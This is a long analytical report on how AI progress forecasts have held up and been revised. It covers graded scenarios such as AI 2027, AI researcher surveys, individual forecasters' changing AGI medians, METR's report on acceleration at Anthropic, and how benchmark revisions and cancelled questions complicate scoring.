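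A forecast's good score over an easy period may also be weak evidence of how it will do over a harder one. On the path that scored 1.04, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. METR's figure in May was 3.1 hours, so the horizon would have to double about every 45 days to get there in time.

The same problem affects the whole scenario, because none of the graded predictions directly tests its most important claim, that automated coding leads to superintelligence within about a year. Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who don't will make similar predictions until AI is far more capable. Lifland thought some evidence would separate the two views sooner, though it might need careful interpretation.

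Outside graders avoid only some of these problems. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would alter each verdict, which makes it harder to change the standard later.

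Another review, *How did Leo do?* (2026), called revenue the essay's clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader objected that it wasn't yet April and that missing by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad. The reviewer agreed that the rating was a bit harsh and softened the wording.

### Company leaders, researchers and sceptics

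In October 2026, Todd (2026) published a much wider comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with what happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

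Todd expected rapid AI progress but still underestimated how quickly scores on FrontierMath would rise. In March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. In August he joined the LEAP panel and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had forecast for 2030.

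He did better on other questions. He forecast an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, twice what most of the panel expected, and thought in October that this was on track. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may be too high. Of five formal forecasts, he counted three as within his stated range and two as far too slow, though some deadlines hadn't yet passed.

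Todd gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. If a score grows by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can signal large gains to come. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts improved.

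The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to validate the result. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected such progress. Todd dates Schmidt's forecast to July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

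But Marcus has also been right when optimists were wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the difficult tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The reviewer judged the forecast correct.

The same review lists many optimistic claims that failed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The reviewer rated this false "in the relevant sense", because lines of code are a poor measure of who does the work. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that a system he was developing would be AGI by the end of 2025, but it was not. Another commentator thought six more months of improvement would let an AI agent called Manus replace half of all white-collar jobs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge,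 one forecast put the top score at 75% by the end of the year, but the best result was 37.2%.

This seems to contradict Todd, who found that almost everyone expected too little, but the two reviews collected their forecasts differently. Todd relied largely on surveys and panels, which record everyone's answer to the same question, whether or not it is interesting. The reviewer of 2025 collected striking public statements, and noted that people who make bold claims about the next year are more likely to expect impressive AI. Many of the failed claims were also about replacing workers or reaching AGI, which are much harder than getting a high benchmark score.

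Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. This is a version of the pace method, with a pace between a third and 100%. It would have given Amodei until September 2026. The rule is easy to satisfy because the window is so wide, and Todd chose it after seeing the results. Applied to a three-year forecast, it would allow up to nine years, and his 18 months of evidence can't show whether that is reasonable.

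Some public predictions are too vague to score even when good measurements exist. In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, but he didn't say how often they would have to succeed. If a 50% success rate is enough, he was right months early, since Claude Opus 4.6 reached a METR time horizon of almost 12 hours at that rate in February. The horizon at an 80% success rate was 3.1 hours in May, well short of eight.

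### One-year predictions that came true later

The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. They publish the reason for every verdict and never change the original wording. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

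Neither figure can be compared with a coin toss, because many of the predictions were about unlikely events, such as a particular takeover falling through. A forecaster who is right about half of those knows a great deal. The predictions also didn't include probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

An analysis of the predictions up to 2024 found that they did best on what AI companies would build and sell, scoring 75% with partial hits counted as half. They scored 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. Investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each, so judging one prediction differently could change either score by up to 25 points. Still, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was also weak on politics and hardware.

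The State of AI Report says its predictions were wrong about timing more often than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year. The report graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model also failed at first but later came true. Sometimes the report predicted the right trend but named the wrong company, as with a prediction about Apple running AI on its devices.

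A missed deadline is therefore good evidence that the forecaster's date was wrong, but only weak evidence that the event won't happen. A reader who wants to keep the prediction needs a new date for it.

### What lasted longest

The broad order of predicted technical developments has stayed accurate longer than most of the dates and numbers. In 2021 Kokotajlo expected companies to turn text predictors into chatbots, then have models write notes to themselves before answering, and later combine models into groups that divide up work and check it. Developers did all of this in roughly that order. He told Collier that he had worked out each step by asking what the obvious next step was with existing technology, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

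He was less successful at predicting how the steps would happen. He thought developers would produce useful assistants by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. The assistants arrived about when he expected, but developers mostly trained them on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He also expected expert Diplomacy play three years after the first popular chatbots, but the two arrived at almost the same time.

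The order of political events has been harder to predict. In AI 2027, the Chinese government has brought the country's AI projects together and given them priority for computing power by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this by August, although they thought the scenario's section on automated coding, set in early 2026, was very accurate. The scenario also gives the leading American company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. In February, its authors estimated the real lead at two months at most.

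Numerical forecasts can be accurate for a while and then quickly become wrong. AI 2027's revenue figure was only 10% too low after nine months. For September 2026, 17 months after publication, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario was still right that revenue would grow very fast, but its figure was more than 40% too low.

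Old forecasts about direction and order also have an unfair advantage over dated numerical forecasts, which can be proved wrong on the day they come due. A claim that one thing will eventually lead to another can stay open for decades. The State of AI Report counted its chip prediction as a miss because it had given the prediction a year to come true. Without that deadline, the report could have counted it as a success in 2022.

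## How often forecasts of AGI's arrival are revised

Nobody can score AGI forecasts until they resolve, so the best evidence of how they age is how much forecasters revise them. Most forecasters publish a median date rather than a set of probabilities, so the available measure is usually how many years the median has moved.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. Since 2016 it has asked AI researchers when there will be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which researchers thought HLMI was 50% likely. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives 2060 for the 2022 survey, which makes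 the next change 13 years instead of 12.)

Public predictions of AGI used to stay roughly the same number of years away, so the predicted date moved later as time passed. An older comparison found that early and then-recent predictions had similar distributions, measured from the year each was made. The surveys have broken this pattern. In 2016, respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years. That fell to 37 years in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

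Nearly two-thirds of the 19-year change happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two and probably explain most of that shift. The forecast had changed by only two years in the six years to 2022, so someone checking then might have concluded that researchers' forecasts barely go out of date.

Different people answered each survey, so these changes aren't strictly revisions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the next survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 1,580 usable answers. A different mix of respondents could move the median even if nobody had changed their mind. The survey team thinks it probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal it sampled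 from.

The wording of the question changes the forecast more than any of the revisions do. In the 2024 survey, the 50% year for when machines could automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than for every task (HLMI). Portfolio reports that the survey team isn't sure why.

The 2042 figure was also almost two years old when it appeared, so it may not have matched researchers' current view. In July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts published them in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. The previous revision moved the forecast five years in 14 months. At that rate, it would have moved another seven and a half years by the time the results came out. That doesn't justify adjusting 2042 to 2034, because a sound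 revision can't be predicted from the last one.

AI may already have reached one of the survey's milestones decades early. The 2054 estimate that Todd quoted for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems probably comes from this survey. According to Mother Jones, an Anthropic mathematician also claimed in November 2026 to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. Mathematicians still have to check the proof.

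### A crowd that moved later and a panel that mostly stayed put

Metaculus has a question on when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. In the 11 months from August 2025 to July 2026, the median forecast moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028.

Most of that move could have come from time passing without the event. In August 2025 the median was 20 months away. If forecasters thought the event had the same chance of happening each month as long as it hadn't happened yet, then after 11 months without it the median would still be 20 months away, in March 2028. Only the remaining five months of the change would need another explanation, such as disappointing news or a stricter reading of the question's rules.

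In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, how important AI will be by 2040. The question was about AI's impact rather than the date of AGI, and it used a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is for the most important technology of its decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

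The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% gave a second answer within one point of their first.

Experts counted as staying within one point may still have changed their forecasts, since a move from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" may fall within that range. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Of the 264 panelists, 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point. These large moves nearly cancelled out in the average, so an individual panelist's old forecast may be further from their current view than the change in the panel's average suggests.

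LEAP has asked for an AGI date only once, in spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

People often quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is 50% likely, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. An overall probability of 50% is 62.5% of the remaining 80%, halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% points, so the overall median is about 2057. If a future survey reported an overall median of 2057, the forecast would seem to have slipped seven years from 2050 when it hadn't changed.

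### Two forecasters since 2018

Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project have left a much more detailed record. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo's median went from 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 in November 2020. The 2070 and 2050 medians are reconstructions. He gave human-level AI by 2040 a 30% chance in 2018 and a 40% chance in early 2020. The 2030 median comes from his statement that there was about a 50% chance of reaching a "point of no return" by 2030, a phrase that may not mean the same thing as AGI.

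He moved to 2029 by August 2021 and to 2027 in December 2022, soon after joining OpenAI. He then stayed at 2027 for two years. In February 2025 he moved to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how much work remains after AI does well on benchmarks. He suspected it convinced him because companies had been getting less from larger training runs. In August, after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he moved to the end of 2029. In November he said "around 2030", since progress was slower than in AI 2027, and by January 2026 his median was December 2030.

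Lifland's record starts in 2021, when his median forecast for AGI was 2060, about thirty years later than Kokotajlo's. He chose so late a date partly because he thought people who work on AI safety were selected for expecting AGI soon. In July 2022 he moved to 2050 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. By January 2024 he was at 2038, probably because of GPT-4, though he no longer remembers exactly why. Spending time around people who expected AGI sooner helped move him to 2035 that summer. By December he had moved to 2032 because of an early version of the group's forecasting model and better results than he expected on RE-Bench.

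His forecast moved earlier until it reached 2031 in April 2025, then began moving later. In July he changed it to 2033 because of corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In November he changed it to 2035 because of the first results from a replacement model.

Many of these revisions came from an argument, a conversation or a corrected forecasting model rather than from a new AI system. Readers therefore can't tell from AI news alone whether someone still stands by an old forecast.

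Both forecasters moved their forecasts earlier again in April 2026, by about a year and a half, largely because METR's time horizons were growing faster. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one.

By a rough calculation, the faster growth rate accounts for about three-quarters of the change in his forecast. The longest 80% horizon that April was 1.5 hours, and three years of work is about 6,000 hours, or 12 doublings away. Those doublings would take 66 months at his old doubling time of 5.5 months, and 48 months at his new one of 4 months. Lowering the requirement from three years of work to one saves another six months. The group's model lets growth speed up over time, so the real split may be different.

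In August 2026 they moved a little earlier again. Lifland and colleagues gave medians for the automated coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2030 (Lifland) and January 2029 (Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group). They had added a method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest version, the gain above 1 keeps doubling until uplift is high enough for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which gives

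$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months},$$

or May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for one unusually strong model, implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. That would bring the date forward to November 2027, so a change of six weeks in one input moves the answer by half a year.

### A mode mistaken for a median

In early 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo now expected AI to destroy humanity later than he had previously forecast. He had moved his date later, but the newspapers exaggerated the change.

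AI 2027 used Daniel Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely for AGI's arrival, which was 2027. His median was already 2028 when it came out. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared his old mode with a newer median or with the output of the group's model. His median moved from 2028 to December 2030, which is about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from 2027 overstates the change by a year.

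The newspapers also mistook Lifland's forecast for Kokotajlo's. The group's website showed results for Lifland's parameter values by default, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did. The group had labeled the values as Lifland's, but it later changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

The displayed date was the model's result with every parameter set to its median value, which can differ a lot from the median result, so it wasn't Lifland's median. Suppose AGI requires two steps, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each step is two years, so adding the medians gives four years. But five of the nine possible combinations take ten years or more, and the median total is ten.

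The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new modes very prominently. Some of the newspapers had also wrongly implied that Kokotajlo was once confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Readers who believed this would have mistaken an ordinary revision for a failed prediction.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest revisions came in November 2026. On 5 November, METR published the results of an eleven-week study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was contributing.

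Based partly on its figure of 1.9 for the growth of benchmark scores, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3, it said in passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change.

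METR made a rough guess that AI itself accounted for 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also gave two reasons the headline number might be too high: the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The number could also be too low as a guide to the coming year if Anthropic automates more of its research.

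Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, far more than a doubling, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Staff had answered informal Slack polls without much effort, and a 12-fold gain for some employees doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast.

The public had seen only part of this before, because METR's figure includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. The technical report for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the speed-up at 1.7. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A forecaster who relied on that report in August would have started from a figure that was already too low.

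Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the company had cut much of the roughly 100-page report because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

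Critics quoted by Mother Jones objected to how much was missing and questioned whether METR can be an effective check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no money from AI companies. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They used a different milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI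 able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The forecasters called METR's report the biggest single reason for their revision. From it, they estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, which is about the result of attributing 80% of METR's 0.9 increase to AI. In August, even the fastest of their model forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

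How surprising the speed-up is depends heavily on where the true figure falls in METR's range. At the low end, Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24. That would not be very surprising, since Greenblatt had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. At the high end, the factor would be 2.6.

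Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several simpler methods, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One method extrapolated staff members' reports of their own productivity, another extrapolated Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it had automated, and others used METR's estimate. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an unusual year at one company would affect them all.

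OpenAI then published its own analysis. It found only a small increase in the pace of progress on a measure similar to METR's, although many OpenAI employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, Mother Jones reports. This counts against assuming that what happened at Anthropic is happening everywhere. But it doesn't settle when the first superhuman AI researcher will arrive, since only one company needs to build it.

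Others reacted very differently to METR's report. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes this view as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely, and that some people were overreacting.

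### How fast the medians moved

The table gives these changes in years of movement per year. Where a forecaster gave only a year, the calculation uses the middle of that year.

| Forecaster and milestone | Earlier median | Later median | Shift per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, HLMI | 2061 (in 2016) | 2059 (in 2022) | 0.3 years earlier |
| AI Impacts survey, HLMI | 2059 (summer 2022) | 2047 (October 2023) | About 10 years earlier |
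| AI Impacts survey, HLMI | 2047 (October 2023) | 2042 (December 2024) | 4.3 years earlier |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | April 2027 (August 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) | 1.5 years later |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2030 (November 2020) | 2027 (December 2022) | 1.4 years earlier |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 (December 2022) | 2027 (January 2025) | None |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 (January 2025) | December 2030 (January 2026) | 3.5 years later |
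| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 (January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | About 6 years earlier |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | November 2027 (August 2026) | About 2 years earlier |
| Kokotajlo, superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) | At least 4 years earlier |
| Lifland, AGI | 2050 (July 2022) | 2032 (December 2024) | 7.4 years earlier |
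| Lifland, AGI | 2031 (April 2025) | January 2035 (January 2026) | 4.7 years later |
| Lifland, automated coder | Early 2032 (January 2026) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) | About 6 years earlier |
| Lifland, automated coder | Mid-2030 (April 2026) | January 2030 (August 2026) | About 1 year earlier |
| Lifland, superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) | About 13 years earlier |

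The highest rate, Lifland's in November, is based on only about three months, in which he moved his forecast by about three years. He couldn't keep revising at that rate for a year, because another nine months would put the milestone in the past. The forecasters are also more likely to publish when they have changed their minds, which makes revisions look faster over short intervals than they usually are.

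Forecasts of AGI's arrival typically move by a few years per year, in either direction. But Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 for two years, so his two-year-old forecast still matched his view in January 2025. A year later, the 2027 date was three and a half years off his updated median.

Even when a forecaster moves the median by many years, the old forecast may be only slightly less accurate. When Kokotajlo's reconstructed median went from 2070 to 2050, his probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose by only 10 percentage points. The expected loss on the Brier score is the square of the revision, so someone who kept using the old probability would expect to lose 0.01. Most of his probability was spread so thinly over distant decades that a small change moved the median a long way.

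The November revisions moved the median three years instead of twenty, but the old forecast lost at least twice as much accuracy. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, so his chance for the end of 2027 was probably about 20%. AI that can automate all white-collar work is harder to build, so its chance should have been lower. By November, he and his colleagues gave this harder milestone at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. The chance had risen by 15 points or more in under three months, which gave anyone still using the August forecast an expected loss of at least 0.02.

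### Could anyone have predicted the revisions?

If forecasters respond to news too slowly, their revisions should tend to continue in the same direction. All three changes in the AI Impacts series were towards earlier dates. On its own, this is weak evidence of slow updating, because three random moves would all go the same way a quarter of the time. The evidence is slightly stronger because HLMI did not arrive between surveys, which by itself would have pushed the date later.

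Kokotajlo and Lifland provide a longer series. If "around 2030" and "2035" in November 2025 count as the same positions they held in January 2026, each of them changed his median ten times between his first recorded forecast and November 2026. Kokotajlo moved earlier four times, later three times and then earlier three times. Lifland moved earlier five times, later twice and earlier three times. (The last three moves use the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher.)

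Each record therefore changed direction only twice in nine opportunities. If every move were equally likely to go either way, a record would change direction two or fewer times about 9% of the time. The two records aren't separate evidence, because the forecasters work together and persuade each other. Medians can also drift in one direction without the forecasters making a mistake. Still, slow reactions would produce this pattern.

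Some evidence supports Mowshowitz's complaint that the November revisions were overdue. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Mowshowitz was also surprised that METR's own researchers hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

There was a good reason to wait, though, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear that a company is speeding up. Confirmation from a group that had seen internal data was new evidence, even if the number was familiar. The AI Futures Project also publishes forecasts only every few months, so some of its members may have changed their minds before November.

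The criticism that forecasters update late is more convincing for 2025. METR had reported signs of faster growth that spring, but Kokotajlo and Lifland both pushed their forecasts later over the next nine months. When they moved them earlier again in April 2026, they cited new models that continued the fast trend since 2024. A forecaster who had given that trend more weight at the start might have avoided both revisions.

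Even so, their past revisions don't reliably predict the next one. Guessing that each move would follow the direction of the previous one would have been right seven times out of nine for each forecaster. Guessing "earlier" every time would have been right six times for Kokotajlo and seven for Lifland, so knowing the direction of the last move adds almost nothing to knowing that the dates have generally moved earlier. The first rule would also have failed in January 2026, when newspapers were reporting that AGI had been delayed. A reader using it would have expected another delay, but both forecasters then moved their dates earlier three times in a row.

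## When the measure, the question or the conditions change

A forecast with the right number can still mislead later readers because what it refers to has changed. Researchers replace the tasks in a benchmark, companies drop the categories a question depends on, and a new law could remove a condition the forecaster assumed. Even if a benchmark stays the same, its scores can become a worse guide to what people want to know.

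### New tasks under an old name

METR has changed its time horizon measure several times but kept the name. For Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes, and then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

Recent models had longer horizons on the new version. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes on the original tasks and GPT-5 had 137 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. On the new tasks, they had 121 and 214 minutes. OpenAI released the models 113 days apart, so the gain implies a doubling time of 197 days on the original tasks and 137 days on the new ones. Two noisy measurements can't establish a trend, but the models and dates are the same in both cases, so the difference in doubling time comes entirely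 from how METR measured the horizons.

After the tasks changed, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times a year before 2024. Some of that acceleration was probably real, since METR had also seen signs of faster growth on the original tasks, but the new tasks made it look larger. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. On that view, neither growth rate is the true one, and a forecast of a doubling time applies only to the tasks the forecaster had in mind.

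Suppose someone predicted in August 2025 that a model would soon have twice GPT-5's horizon. On the original tasks, that meant 4 hours 34 minutes. Twice GPT-5's new value is 7 hours 8 minutes, so a reader who compared the original number with a new measurement would conclude too early that the forecast had come true. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the new tasks also widened the gaps between models. GPT-5's horizon was 1.49 times o3's on the original tasks and 1.77 times o3's on the new ones. If the same relationship held beyond GPT-5, a doubling on the original tasks would correspond to a factor of 2.7 on the new ones, and the forecast would mean 9 hours 37 minutes. At best, a reader can treat it as a forecast of roughly seven to ten hours. METR calculated the original version only for models released up to November 2025, so forecasts on that version for later models have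 no official result to compare with.

### Running out of hard tasks

The new tasks didn't stay difficult for long either. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do most of the tasks.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to place the model's ability between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

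A forecast can therefore become impossible to score before its deadline. For Anthropic's Mythos preview, METR could only say that the horizon was at least 16 hours, the point above which it considers its measurements unreliable. That showed a forecast of 10 hours was too low, but not whether a forecast of 20 hours was closer than one of 100.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus pointed out that METR had run out of hard tasks only at the 50% success rate. Mythos's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, well within the range of the tasks, so forecasts of that horizon could still resolve. Marcus would also like to see results at 95% or 99%. Those would leave more room before the tasks ran out, but would be very sensitive to mistakes in the tasks. If one task in twenty were impossible because of a scoring error, even a perfect model would succeed only 95% of the time.

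METR changed the tasks again in November 2026, when it published its latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the added tasks require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. A forecast made in mid-2025 about "METR's time horizon" in 2027 now predates two changes to the tasks. Forecasters can reduce this problem by naming the version they mean and saying what should happen to the forecast if METR stops using that version.

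### Correcting the answer key

In June 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* a correction to FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems.

How an old forecast translates to the new version depends on how the errors affected scoring. If they had no effect, a forecast of 40% on the old version still means 40% on the new one. If correct answers to all the faulty problems were marked wrong, a model could score only on the other 58% of problems, and a score of 40% would mean that it had solved 40/58 of those, or 69%. If it did equally well on the repaired problems, it would score 69% on the new version. The true equivalent is probably between 40% and 69%, though errors that made problems too easy would lower it.

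Even with a range this wide, we can tell that Todd's forecast was too low. On the same assumptions, his 32% for the end of 2026 would become at most about 55%, far below the 94% that models had reached by September. AI Digest's respondents were scored against the old version, so the correction doesn't change the finding that their forecast of 40% was nearly perfect.

The same survey shows that a match can be less exact than it looks. The forecast for RE-Bench also came very close, but Epoch AI notes that the official result came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. The highest possible score on a single task ranges from 1.25 to 2.53, so it matters which two were missing. Two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, might have scored higher, but nobody had tested them on the benchmark.

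### Questions that nobody can settle

In its survey, AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high during 2025. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its safety framework, so the question resolved as "not applicable".

It would be wrong to count this as a "no", because OpenAI had stopped rating persuasion under that framework, not found that the risk was still medium. Adding persuasion as a "no" would improve the respondents' average Brier score on OpenAI's risk ratings from 0.26 to 0.23, and adding it as a "yes" would worsen it to 0.28. Leaving it out is fairer, but then the record covers only questions that could still be answered.

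Someone who wants to know how persuasive AI has become needs another measure and a new forecast of it, because they can't learn this from the 40% or the cancelled question.

Forecasts of AGI have a related problem, because people use the term for different things. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI seems to include physical work, while the AI Futures Project's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks. Some of the gap between the 2042 from AI Impacts' survey and Kokotajlo's December 2030 may therefore be the time needed to build good robots, rather than disagreement about how fast AI is improving. After METR's report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz similarly complained that people discussing their "timelines" were often predicting dates for different milestones.

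A single group can also change its milestones. The AI Futures Project used to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, then switched to an automated coder, which is somewhat easier to reach. A forecaster who gave 2030 for the first and later gave 2030 for the second would have come to expect slower progress, even though the date stayed the same.

### A share of votes mistaken for a probability

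The Forecasting Research Institute sometimes asks LEAP's members to predict what the panel itself will conclude years later. This gives questions on vague topics, such as the overall speed of AI progress, a definite way to resolve, but it also makes the answers easy to misread.

One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

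Readers objected, and the blogger titotal published a detailed analysis of the error. The first problem was that, of the three scenarios, the one closest to reality could still be inaccurate. A panelist might choose "rapid" in 2030 even if AI still wrote mediocre novels, because the other two descriptions were less accurate.

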